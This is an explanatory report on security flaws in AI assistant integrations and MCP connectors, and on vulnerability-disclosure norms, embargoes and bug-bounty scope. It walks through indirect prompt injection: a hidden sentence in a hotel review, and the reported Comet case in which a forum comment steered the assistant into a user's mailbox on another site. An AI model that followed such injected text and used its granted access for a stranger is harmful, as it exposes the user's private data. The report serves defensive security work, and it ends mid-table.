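# Disclosing and fixing security flaws in AI assistant integrations, and auditing their cross-domain access

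## How AI assistants reach other services, and how security flaws are reported

An integration is any link that lets an AI assistant read from another product or act in it. Some integrations are in the browser, either as an extension or as an assistant that the browser's maker has built in. Others are connectors, which each give an assistant access to one outside service, such as a mailbox or a document store, through the user's account. Without integrations, a model can only list steps for the user to carry out by hand. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes this nuisance at some length. Integrations let the assistant find the document and send the email itself, but a flaw in one connection can expose data in another.

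To contain that risk, security researchers look for flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them, mostly under customs developed for ordinary installed software. The companies also audit their own products to learn which services and websites can reach each other through an assistant.

### Sessions, tokens and the Model Context Protocol

In a hypothetical example, an assistant can read web pages and its user's mail. The user, Ana, opens a page of hotel reviews and asks for a summary. Her request has nothing to do with her mail, but the assistant can still access her mailbox by one of two routes.

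One way an AI assistant can reach another service is through the user's logged-in session. When Ana signs in to her webmail, the mail site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request so the site can treat those requests as hers. An assistant working inside that browser can open the mail page just as Ana would. The site receives an ordinary request from a signed-in user, and nobody asks Ana for separate permission.

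The other route is an access token, usually issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Ana signs in at the mail service, which shows her the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading messages or both reading and sending them, and issues a token once she agrees. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the mail service checks that it is valid and covers the action. OAuth permissions limit the damage, so an assistant with a read-only token cannot send anything from Ana's account. But the token carries no information about why the assistant is making a request, so the mail service cannot distinguish a request Ana made from one triggered by a sentence on the hotel page.

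The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these links, so a developer who writes one mailbox "server" can offer it to any assistant that supports the protocol. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists the parties a connection can involve: a user, a host (the application in which the assistant runs), one or more clients, one or more servers, one or more authorisation servers, and the databases and online services behind all of these.

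An authorisation boundary is the point in that chain where a product must check who is asking and what they may do. In the version of November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional. It recommended its own procedure for servers that clients reach over the web, and left servers on the user's own machine to take their credentials from their environment. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the authorisation rules in the current version, dated 28 July 2026, are closer to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a companion standard for confirming a user's identity. That should make each link more secure, but it does not settle what an assistant may do with data from one link once it has another link open, because a token for the mailbox governs only the mailbox.

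### How an assistant joins what the browser keeps apart

People have always visited dubious websites while signed in to important ones, and browsers make this tolerable with the same-origin rule. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the http and https versions of the same site count as two origins, so a document from one may not look inside a document from the other. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter from a university textbook on computer security, explains the rule with an example much like Ana's situation, in which a malicious site and a Gmail inbox are open at the same time.

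The W3C notes that there is no single same-origin policy, since the details vary from one browser function to another. On the network, one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. A ban on sending would also ban links between sites, which the web depends on. The privacy of Ana's mail therefore depends almost entirely on the ban on receiving.

An assistant gets around that ban without breaking it. It reads the hotel page on Ana's behalf and can also read her mailbox, and the text of both goes into the material the model uses to work out its next step. The browser has no violation to block, because no script from one origin has accessed another. If the assistant then posts something to the hotel site, it is sending data, which the rule mostly allows.

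Often this is what the user wants. Ana might ask the assistant to compare the reviews with the booking confirmation in her inbox. It becomes a problem when someone else makes the choice for her. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an assistant follows as if it were the user's instruction. A language model receives Ana's request and the hotel page as one run of text, so a sentence a stranger put in a review can have the same effect as one Ana typed. Researchers call this form indirect because the instruction arrives inside a page or document.

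The assistant is then what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program made to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The assistant can open Ana's mail and does so for the stranger, who cannot. Every check at the mail service passes because the checks test the assistant's authority, which is genuine. The problem does not depend on language models. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists it first among the attacks it covers and describes it in proxy servers, which are ordinary programs that relay requests between a client and another service.

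In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib reported that when a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarize a page, it passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. Comet also had no effective check to stop actions unrelated to the summary. In their demonstration, a comment on a public forum was enough to get the assistant into the user's mailbox on a different site. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was building a rival assistant, but their description makes the missing checks clear enough.

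They conclude that the same-origin rule is "effectively useless" against this kind of attack. That is fair for anything the assistant does, though the rule still restricts the page's own scripts, as intended. All the fixes they propose are changes to the assistant and the browser around it. The browser should mark page content as untrusted, and something other than the model should compare each proposed action with what the user asked for. The user should confirm sensitive steps, such as sending an email, just before they happen. They also want browsing by the assistant kept separate from everyday browsing, so that users don't enter the more powerful mode by accident. They think marking the content is not enough on its own, and that the product must also treat the model's output as possibly unsafe once the model has processed untrusted text.

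### Three kinds of cross-domain access

Cross-domain access is access through an assistant from one website, service or customer account to another. These three kinds of boundary have different checks and often different owners.

Comet is an example of access between websites. The assistant works inside the browser and uses the user's sessions, so it can reach every site where the user is signed in. The mail site can't tell the assistant from Ana, so the browser or the extension has to check that her request calls for webmail before the assistant goes there from the hotel page.

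An AI assistant can move information between services connected to one account without a browser tab. Say Ana has given the assistant a mail connector and a separate tool for fetching web pages. She has approved both, and each works within its permissions. But she has not approved, or even been asked about, letting text from the page tool determine what the assistant does through the mail connector. OAuth offers little help, since each service grants its own token without any information about the other. The assistant's vendor should check for this, because only the vendor can see both connections. It might block the mail connector while the assistant is handling untrusted text, or ask Ana before using it.

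Access between customers' accounts is an older problem that can occur without prompt injection. Ana's vendor stores a record of her mail connection on its servers, alongside other customers' records. When the server receives a request for that record, it must check that the record belongs to the account making the request. If it checks only that the request comes from a signed-in customer, another customer, Ben, could receive Ana's mail through his own copy of the assistant. The vendor can correct this with a hosted fix, changing its own servers to check ownership on every such request, so Ana doesn't have to install anything.

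A product can be secure at one of these boundaries and vulnerable at another. A perfect ownership test does not protect against hostile text in a hotel review, and a browser that requests permission before every visit to a mailbox may still depend on a server that mixes up its customers. Any claim that an assistant "isolates" data should therefore specify from whom and at which boundary.

### From a report to an advisory

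Suppose a researcher finds that text on a web page can make Ana's assistant read her mail. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. The time the report stays private is called the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has helped researchers and vendors handle such reports since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

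CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes five recurring roles. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter notifies the vendor, and these are often the same person. The vendor created or maintains the product. A deployer has to install the patch or take some other protective step. A coordinator helps the others respond together. The European edition of the International Organization for Standardization's disclosure standard (ISO, 2020) instead defines the vendor as whoever is responsible for remediating the flaw, whether developer, supplier or service provider. This definition is more useful for integrations, because one company may run the assistant, another the MCP server and another the mailbox. The researcher's first difficulty can be working out which of them is missing a security check.

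After receiving a report, the vendor decides whether it is correct and how urgent it is, a step usually called triage. An analyst tries to reproduce the problem, looks for earlier reports of it, and checks whether it falls within the programme scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that the vendor's reporting policy accepts. Reports that pass then compete for the developers' time. With Ana's assistant, an analyst might well accept that the behaviour is real but doubt that it is a vulnerability, if the vendor regards reading untrusted pages as a known risk of the product.

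The vendor then develops and tests a repair, and in CERT/CC's scheme the reporter confirms that it works. This check can reveal that the repair is incomplete, so the steps may repeat several times. Perplexity put in a first fix two days after Brave's report of 25 July 2025, but according to Chaikin and Sahib, a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published on 20 August. Further tests after publication showed that the flaw was not fully fixed.

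Once a repair is ready, the flaw may receive a CVE, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. Vendors of hosted products have not always requested one. The vendor publishes an advisory, and sometimes the reporter or coordinator does too. The elements ISO lists for an advisory include the identifier, the affected products, a description, the impact and severity, the remedy, and credit to the reporter.

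Deployment is the last step in the CERT/CC scheme, and it works differently for hosted assistants. A firm that runs its own mail server reads the advisory and installs the patch. The vendor of a hosted assistant deploys the fix itself, a dual role that CERT/CC mentions for cloud providers, so Ana may have had the fix for weeks by the time an advisory appears. She no longer needs the advisory to act, but she might still need it to learn whether anyone could have read her mail before the fix.

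Many reports never involve a coordinator. In its guide, CERT/CC suggests using one when the reporter lacks experience or time, when several vendors are involved, when the reporter and vendor are in dispute, or when the flaw could affect major infrastructure. Flaws in integrations will often involve several vendors, and CERT/CC says a leak becomes more likely with each added party and each added week of embargo.

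### Full disclosure, bounties and safe harbour

The alternative to coordination is full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes all the details without telling the vendor first. Users learn of the danger immediately and can switch off the mail connector, but attackers also learn of it and can exploit the flaw until the vendor fixes it. CERT/CC warns that publicizing a flaw without offering a course of action can give an adversary the advantage, but it also holds that users deserve to know about flaws in what they use.

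A middle option is to report the flaw privately with a deadline, after which the researcher publishes whether or not a fix exists. People disagree on what to call this. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, uses "coordinated" only for disclosure in which the vendor alone sets the timing, and contrasts its own deadlines with that approach. The word is now commonly used more broadly, to include disclosure after a period agreed or announced at the outset. People also disagree about whether deadlines are fair to vendors.

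Vendors invite reports of security flaws through bug bounties and unpaid reporting policies. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, normally by severity. An unpaid policy, often called a vulnerability disclosure policy, gives an address and some rules and offers thanks at most. Payment attracts more researchers and effort, but it also gives the vendor a reason to keep the scope narrow, because it may have to pay for each category of flaw it accepts. A vendor can run both, with the unpaid policy covering more kinds of flaw than the bounty. If Ana's vendor excludes prompt injection from its bounty, the researcher may still be able to report the flaw without being paid. In a badly drafted programme, however, an "out of scope" report may go unread.

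Testing someone else's system can break computer-misuse law or a product's terms of use. Many disclosure policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise that the vendor will not take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who tests whether Ana's assistant can be steered into a mailbox also sends requests to the mail provider, which has made no such promise. Researchers who use their own test accounts reduce, but do not remove, the risk to other people and probably the legal risk too.

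### What the ISO standards require

Two international standards, meant to be used together, cover this process from the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps. ISO (2020) divides that internal work into preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release, and adds clauses on the responsibilities of a security response team, confidentiality and supply chains.

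ISO's disclosure standard divides the contents of a public policy into required, recommended and optional elements. The only specific required item is a preferred way to make contact. Scope, secure communication, publication, recognition for reporters and what they can expect to hear back are recommended. Legal considerations, where a safe harbour would go, are optional, and so is a disclosure timeline, so a vendor can follow the standard without promising a date. The standard applies only to vendors who choose to practise disclosure, and according to its introduction, no single fixed process could suit every case.

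Both standards are older than AI assistants with connectors. The disclosure standard dates from October 2018. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision (ISO, 2018), and it registered the project for a new edition on 8 October 2025. The third edition of the handling standard is at the working draft stage. ISO says this edition widens the audience from vendors to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities, which might eventually suit a field where the assistant, the connector and the data belong to different companies.

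### Project Zero's timetable

ISO leaves the timeline open, so researchers set their own deadlines, and Project Zero's is among the best known. From 2021, its "90+30" rule gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. A vendor that needed more time could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after each report. Willis (2025) stressed that the team publishes no technical details at that point.

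That rule is no longer in force, although many descriptions still give it as current. On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced it with "Full 90", under which details are published 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. The new policy drops the extra 30 days and the grace period. The interval falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table compares the new intervals with the worked examples for the old rule in Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

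| When the vendor releases a fix | Details under 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Full 90 (from 13 November 2026) | Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| No fix | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, the change keeps the details secret for longer when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly. A fix before day 60 used to lead to publication before day 90, but the details now stay private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Shorter intervals would put more pressure on vendors. Under Full 30, both vendors in the table would have the details published while their users were still exposed.

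Silvanovich's reasons are mostly about AI. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner, and work out a flaw from its patch so fast that a quiet period after the patch protects hardly anyone. They have also increased the number of vulnerabilities the team finds in some targets from a few a year to several a week, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one. Vendors the team consulted objected that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies with no hope of meeting it might stop trying, so the team chose a gradual schedule. A separate Google policy covers flaws already under attack. The team may also publish early when others have made the details public, and it still allows rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

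It is less clear how well this timetable suits AI assistants. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list that came out of the 2025 trial, included no AI assistants when the team updated it on 3 November 2026. It listed products such as image and audio codecs, graphics drivers and operating systems. Much of the old rule concerned the time users take to install a patch, which a hosted fix cuts to almost nothing. The new rule does suit assistants in one respect, because the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. Silvanovich notes that this has always been hard to establish when the code is not public and does not ship to users. Most of the code behind an assistant like Ana's is of this kind. The team will still track fixes and tell vendors when one is inadequate.

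## Four views of what researchers and vendors owe each other

Suppose a researcher tells Ana's vendor that text on a web page can make the assistant read her mail. The vendor answers that this is a known risk of letting a model read the web, and gives no date for a change. People disagree about what the researcher may do next. Some would treat the flaw like any other vulnerability and publish at the deadline. Several large vendors reserve the decision about when to publish for themselves. Some open-source maintainers think a long embargo now helps attackers more than users. Others want a broader reporting system, because the current one doesn't cover many of the ways AI products fail.

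The same organisation can hold more than one of these views, depending on whether it is sending a report or receiving one.

### Ordinary norms should apply unchanged

Ana loses the same mail whether a server skipped an ownership check or a model followed an instruction in a hotel review. The engineers who fix the flaw need to know the cause, but on this view it doesn't entitle the vendor to extra secrecy. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google treats the disclosure of flaws in its generative AI products like that of any other flaws. It asks for reasonable notice, and a researcher who wants a reward must give Google time to fix the flaw before publishing. Beyond that, Google does not try to control what researchers publish.

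The argument for deadlines is that vendors were slow to fix flaws without them. For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero says that after it set deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year comparison and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. By 29 July 2025, the team had tracked 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

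These figures are Project Zero's own, and the team acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come at other researchers' expense. The team argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by potential harm.

Project Zero also argues that a privately reported flaw may already be known to attackers, who find or buy many of the same flaws that researchers report. The team cannot know for sure when attackers have a particular flaw, but it considers the overlap frequent enough to plan for.

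Opponents of disclosure deadlines worry most that publishing a flaw when the deadline expires without a fix could help attackers. Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short run. Its reports typically cover only one of the several flaws that a real attack needs, and building the rest of the attack takes considerable skill. Attackers with that skill could usually have found another way in.

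That reply suits a flaw in a graphics driver much better than a flaw in Ana's assistant. Project Zero itself says that some attackers wait for published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors. Prompt injection comes close to that description because the attack is a piece of text, and a stranger might be able to use a full demonstration with very few changes. Silvanovich has since weakened the reply for ordinary software too, by arguing that a flaw reported in 2026 puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier.

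A defender of ordinary norms can still answer that a researcher can name the missing check and the products it affects without publishing the payload. Ana, warned of the danger, could then disconnect her mailbox while she waits. Project Zero's early notices partly follow this approach. Willis called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but conceded that they may bring unwelcome attention to vendors who have no other companies downstream and who alone can fix their flaws. Many makers of hosted assistants are in that position. Willis accepted this drawback because such vendors accounted for a minority of the team's reports, but that reason would not hold for researchers who mainly study assistants.

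Waiting for a fix before publishing is also difficult, as the incomplete repairs to Comet showed. Someone outside the company has to know that the fix works. Publishing on a set date avoids that problem but sometimes exposes users to attack.

When a vendor calls a report invalid or declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero immediately publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It then treats the report as an ordinary bug, which people are normally free to discuss. The team says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity. People who report flaws in AI assistants could face such refusals more often, because several vendors exclude whole categories of model behaviour in advance.

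### The vendor should decide

Ana's vendor can repair its own servers and protect all its users the same afternoon. Until it does, a public notice about the flaw may help attackers more than it helps Ana.

OpenAI's rules follow this logic. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes, including those that require user action, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. It asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and promises to share the report only with relevant partners. The two sides agree on a publication date once OpenAI has a fix or a sufficient mitigation.

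Some model behaviour may have no complete fix. Brown and Jaycox gave this as one reason why Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty. Jailbreaks are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and any model may have an infinite number of them. A jailbreak also tends to affect only the session of the person who types it, and staff struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Even a careful report with a video can be hard to confirm. If staff try the input and nothing happens, they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behaviour appears about once in a hundred attempts.

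These are good reasons for treating jailbreaks differently, but they are weaker excuses for a leak from Ana's mailbox, where the person harmed did not write the text. Reports on AI products also seem to have been worth the trouble, judging by Google's own numbers. Google received more than 140 in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate for its wider bounty.

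Vendors have tended to judge reports by demonstrated impact. Microsoft rates prompt injection critical when an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating falls to important if the attack needs a click or more from the victim. Under Microsoft's rules, getting an assistant to reveal its system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, does not count as finding a vulnerability. Anthropic, in its bounty rules of May 2026, requires a working proof of concept with every report and may close theoretical findings written by AI. OpenAI (2026) requires, in its Safety Bug Bounty for harms that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, that an outsider's text hijack the user's agent at least half the time.

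Triage staff need some test of this kind because flaws that appear only rarely are hard to confirm. If a behaviour appears once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent, an analyst who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100). But if the assistants of 10,000 people read the hostile hotel review, about 100 of them would follow it at that rate, and the flaw would still fall far short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. A reproducibility threshold measures how easily a vendor can confirm a report, and is a poor guide to how many users an attacker could reach. OpenAI does leave some room for other harmful actions by its agents if the reporter can show "plausible and material harm".

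Vendors can also claim to know things that an outside researcher doesn't, such as which fixes are under way. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for flaws that let commands run without the approval window in Claude Code, its coding assistant. It still welcomed reports of such flaws but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the general fix would cover them. Fixing related flaws together is better engineering than patching them one by one, but a researcher whose report is closed for this reason has to trust that the general fix will arrive and cover the flaw they reported.

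That trust is the weak point of the vendors' position, because vendors judge reports about their own products. Anthropic has sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists, and researchers may not tell anyone they have found one until the company confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it sets no deadline for the written confirmation. Its rules do not settle whether a researcher still needs permission after Anthropic has rejected the report, although they also refer researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. Under Project Zero's practice, the researcher could publish once the vendor rejected the report.

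A vendor that can fix its product in an afternoon won't necessarily do so. Project Zero's account of a decade of slow fixes mostly concerned installed software, so it is only indirect evidence about hosted assistants. But Project Zero's explanation was that vendors had little reason to hurry while nobody outside was watching, and hosting doesn't change that.

The vendors' best reply is that a deadline stays the same however hard the problem is. OpenAI at least gives other companies the patience it asks for itself. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, leaves timelines open-ended by default. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need longer collaboration to fix properly. It kept the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so.

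### Embargoes must shrink

Eleven months later, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. Anand argues that the 90-day window rests on four assumptions that language models have broken. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes these assumptions and Anand's cases. The last column of the table covers how far each point applies to a hosted assistant.

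| Assumption behind the 90 days | Why Anand thinks it has failed | Does the point carry over to a hosted assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| The finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw | Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already done so within six weeks | Yes, since anyone with an account can test the assistant |
| Other finders will take their time | A triage worker described waves of near-identical reports within days of an AI-assisted find | Yes, for the same reason |
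| The vendor has a head start on the patch | An embargo on Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw, collapsed within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch | Partly, since one company can often repair its own servers without coordinating with others |
| Attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack | With a language model's help, Anand did it in 30 minutes for React, a widely used web framework | Mostly no, since the vendor's patch stays on its own servers |

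Anand wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency from the moment the report arrives, and wants researchers to press for shorter embargoes. The cases are vivid, but one person chose them, and two of the three concern open-source code that anyone can search with an AI tool. The shop flaw let anyone complete a purchase without paying, and many people might find a mistake like that with or without a model. Still, Anand's argument does not depend on every flaw attracting eleven reporters, because a vendor cannot tell from a single report how many other people know about the flaw, and some of them will never report it.

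People who handle vulnerability reports debated the question in the spring of 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates such reports for several large projects, began the thread with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). Stanley described an unending flood of reports from researchers using language models, and was tempted to assume that anyone could find what a model had found and to stop handling those reports in secret.

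The opening message also warned that maintainers were asking public AI services to help them write patches for embargoed flaws, and that the operators might train later models on those conversations. Others in the discussion thought this risk was small for now. Dahlman (2026) pointed out that the lists that receive reports of such flaws allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Colleagues who wrote to Stanley privately estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. The argument for shorter embargoes therefore rests mainly on several people finding the same flaw independently.

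Jacob Bachmeyer took the firmest position on that point, arguing that maintainers should treat flaws found with a language model as already public. Willy Tarreau (2026) was doing this in practice, removing unnecessary details from the description of a fix, then merging and releasing it instead of holding it back. "Embargoes now play against security," Tarreau wrote, because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers keep quiet about a flaw that someone else may find.

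Dahlman objected that some flaws found with AI are harder to find than others. A small model on a desktop computer might find one, while another might take a well-funded laboratory tens of thousands of dollars of computing. The colleagues who defended existing practice told Stanley much the same, that somebody with enough time and money can find any vulnerability, and that this was true before AI. Tarreau thought the model's size mattered less than the persistence of its user, who could run a small model several times and push it to search further.

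The thread offered little evidence, but it suggested that separate groups can find the same flaw before it is made public. Bachmeyer (2026) quoted Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's Linux distribution and had seen several independent groups report the same flaw while it was under embargo. A correspondent signing as ROI AI, from a company's sales address, had sent about a dozen reports to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. But as Bachmeyer replied, many projects now discard poor AI-written reports without answering, so this shows little.

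The case for keeping reports private rests on how few people there are to do the repairs, not on duplicates being rare. ROI AI (2026) argued that a private report lets a project work at its own pace, whereas a public one adds time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer suspected that a machine had written the messages, but Dahlman had made a more careful version of the argument weeks earlier. Dahlman argued that language models have made it easier to find flaws faster than they have made it easier to write secure code. Dahlman thought that opening every report to the public would not produce more fixes and would pull developers from one alarm to the next, when they should drop everything only when "there is actually a fire".

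Stanley answered from experience that secrecy takes up the time of the same few people. Coordinators who handle every report privately make more mistakes, some of which break the embargo before a fix is ready. If a project publishes a report as soon as it arrives, the wider community can help fix the flaw. Bachmeyer added that if working in secret slows the patch, an embargo can prolong the danger it is meant to limit. Stanley did not go as far as Bachmeyer, however, and ended the exchange by advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services during one.

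This last argument is stronger for some AI assistants than for others. If the flaw is in an open-source MCP server, volunteers can read the code and suggest a repair. Only Ana's vendor can repair its own servers, so immediate publication would put pressure on the vendor without helping it fix the flaw. For hosted products, the stronger reason for a short embargo is that other people may already have the same attack.

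In November 2026 large organisations wrote some of these ideas into their policies. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company will shorten its 90-day disclosure window for flaws it reports to others from 1 January 2027. The new window will be 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. The company's reasons are that models can now help write the fixes and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

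Anthropic tried to address Dahlman's objection about overworked developers. It will include a patch or mitigation where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows for 14 more days when a maintainer is making progress. The company accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in a published specification, may need a separate timetable. The second exception would presumably cover a flaw in the design of MCP, which many vendors would have to fix together.

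Anthropic and Project Zero are both shortening their deadlines, but they disagree about when to publish technical details. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes them in full, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day pause, which Silvanovich thinks can give people a false sense of secrecy. The disagreement matters less for a hosted assistant, because Ana has nothing to install.

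Anthropic's disclosure policy for flaws that Claude finds generally excludes reports about Anthropic's own products, so the new deadlines do not bind the company when it receives a report. A researcher in its bounty program must still wait for written confirmation. Anthropic's stated reason for shorter windows, that someone else will probably find the same bug, applies to its own products as much as to anyone's, although the company could say that users of a hosted service don't need a deadline to protect them because they have no patch to install.

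### AI needs a wider reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and co-authors, calls for a reporting system that covers safety flaws as well as security flaws and can pass one report to many vendors. It disputes two assumptions made by all the proposals so far, that a report describes a security flaw and that it goes to the company responsible.

A borderline case shows the need for a broader scope. Suppose nobody attacks Ana's assistant, but it misreads her request and emails her booking details to the wrong hotel. A security team may close the report because no outsider has gained access, even though Ana's data has gone to a stranger. OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers agents and MCP, and takes reports of meaningful harm that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The safety and security teams can also pass reports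 to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme does not have to start again.

The tests that vendors run may miss the same cases. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that people who attack AI systems to test them focus too much on the model and too little on how models, users and surroundings affect each other. Their critical essay includes no measurements of what narrower testing has missed, but it describes the problem with integrations well. The harm in Ana's case comes from having the mail connector and the page reader open at once, so a tester who checks only the model's answers could miss it.

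Vendors worry mainly that a wider scope would bring too many reports. Google could not find a workable rule for duplicate jailbreaks, and open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. If any bad output counted, the few serious reports could be lost among thousands of complaints about rude answers. OpenAI's programme is a possible compromise. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI will consider a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That rule is easier to apply, but it excludes harms that nobody yet knows how to fix, and people outside the company may have the most reason to hear about those.

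Passing one report to several vendors is a separate proposal, and its opponents have more evidence. The case for it is that a sentence that misleads Ana's assistant may also mislead a rival's, especially if both use the same model or connector. At present, the researcher would have to write to each company under separate rules on scope and secrecy. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, but it forbids them to share details of the flaw in its own product with any third party before it confirms in writing. A researcher can therefore test the rival's assistant and report the result, but may have to leave out that Anthropic's product has the same weakness. Anthropic says participants in its separate bounty for model safety must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they join.

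Project Zero has declined by default to share its reports with third parties, even those affected by a flaw. When people shared reports under embargo, the team saw a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who was included. A system that sent reports of every AI flaw to a dozen vendors would face these problems, and each vendor might employ someone who could use the report to attack a competitor's users.

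Supporters can reply that otherwise one vendor often repairs its product while the others learn of the flaw from the public write-up. When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software that affects many projects at once, it aims under its own rules to notify them all, and to give each maintainer the help it needs, before the flaw becomes public. It is unclear whether anyone can run such a service for flaws in AI products without the leaks that Project Zero describes. A short embargo would help, but it becomes harder to meet with each additional vendor.

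### The questions that divide them

- Does a flaw count as a vulnerability whenever a stranger can reach a user's data through an assistant, or only when the vendor can reproduce it and agrees that it counts?
- How long should a report stay private when the vendor can repair its own servers quickly, but other people may already have found the same flaw?
- Is a patch enough if it stops the reported attack while a differently worded one might still succeed?
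- What does an audit prove about access between services if the auditors tested the model and each connector separately?
- Who should learn of a flaw that the vendor has already repaired on its own servers, and should that include rival vendors whose products may share it?

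## Which flaws in an AI assistant count as vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a flaw in an assistant like Ana's may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel, not even an email address. Only 18% had policies that mentioned AI. Every vendor that listed access to other people's data accepted it as a vulnerability. Vendors were less sure about prompt injection, and most of those that mentioned jailbreaks rejected them.

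### What 264 vendors put in writing

Piao and colleagues built their sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, rather than from companies' own descriptions, because many companies advertise AI that they barely use. They merged the entries so that each company appeared once. The sample includes model makers such as OpenAI and Google, coding assistants, chatbot platforms and data science tools. The team looked for each company's policy on its own site, in security.txt files (a standard file that lists a website's contacts for researchers), on three bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

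The researchers found 168 documents and used their headings to split them into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, extending a scheme from earlier research on ordinary disclosure policies. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI, they also coded 422 passages by theme. Two authors separately coded the same random 100 passages. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first author then coded the rest alone, so about three quarters of the coding depends on one person's reading.

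About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. Model makers did best, with 8% having no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms. The team suggests that those platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot. The team may also have missed a few contact addresses, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

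The table shows how often the policies placed some common kinds of AI flaw in or out of programme scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
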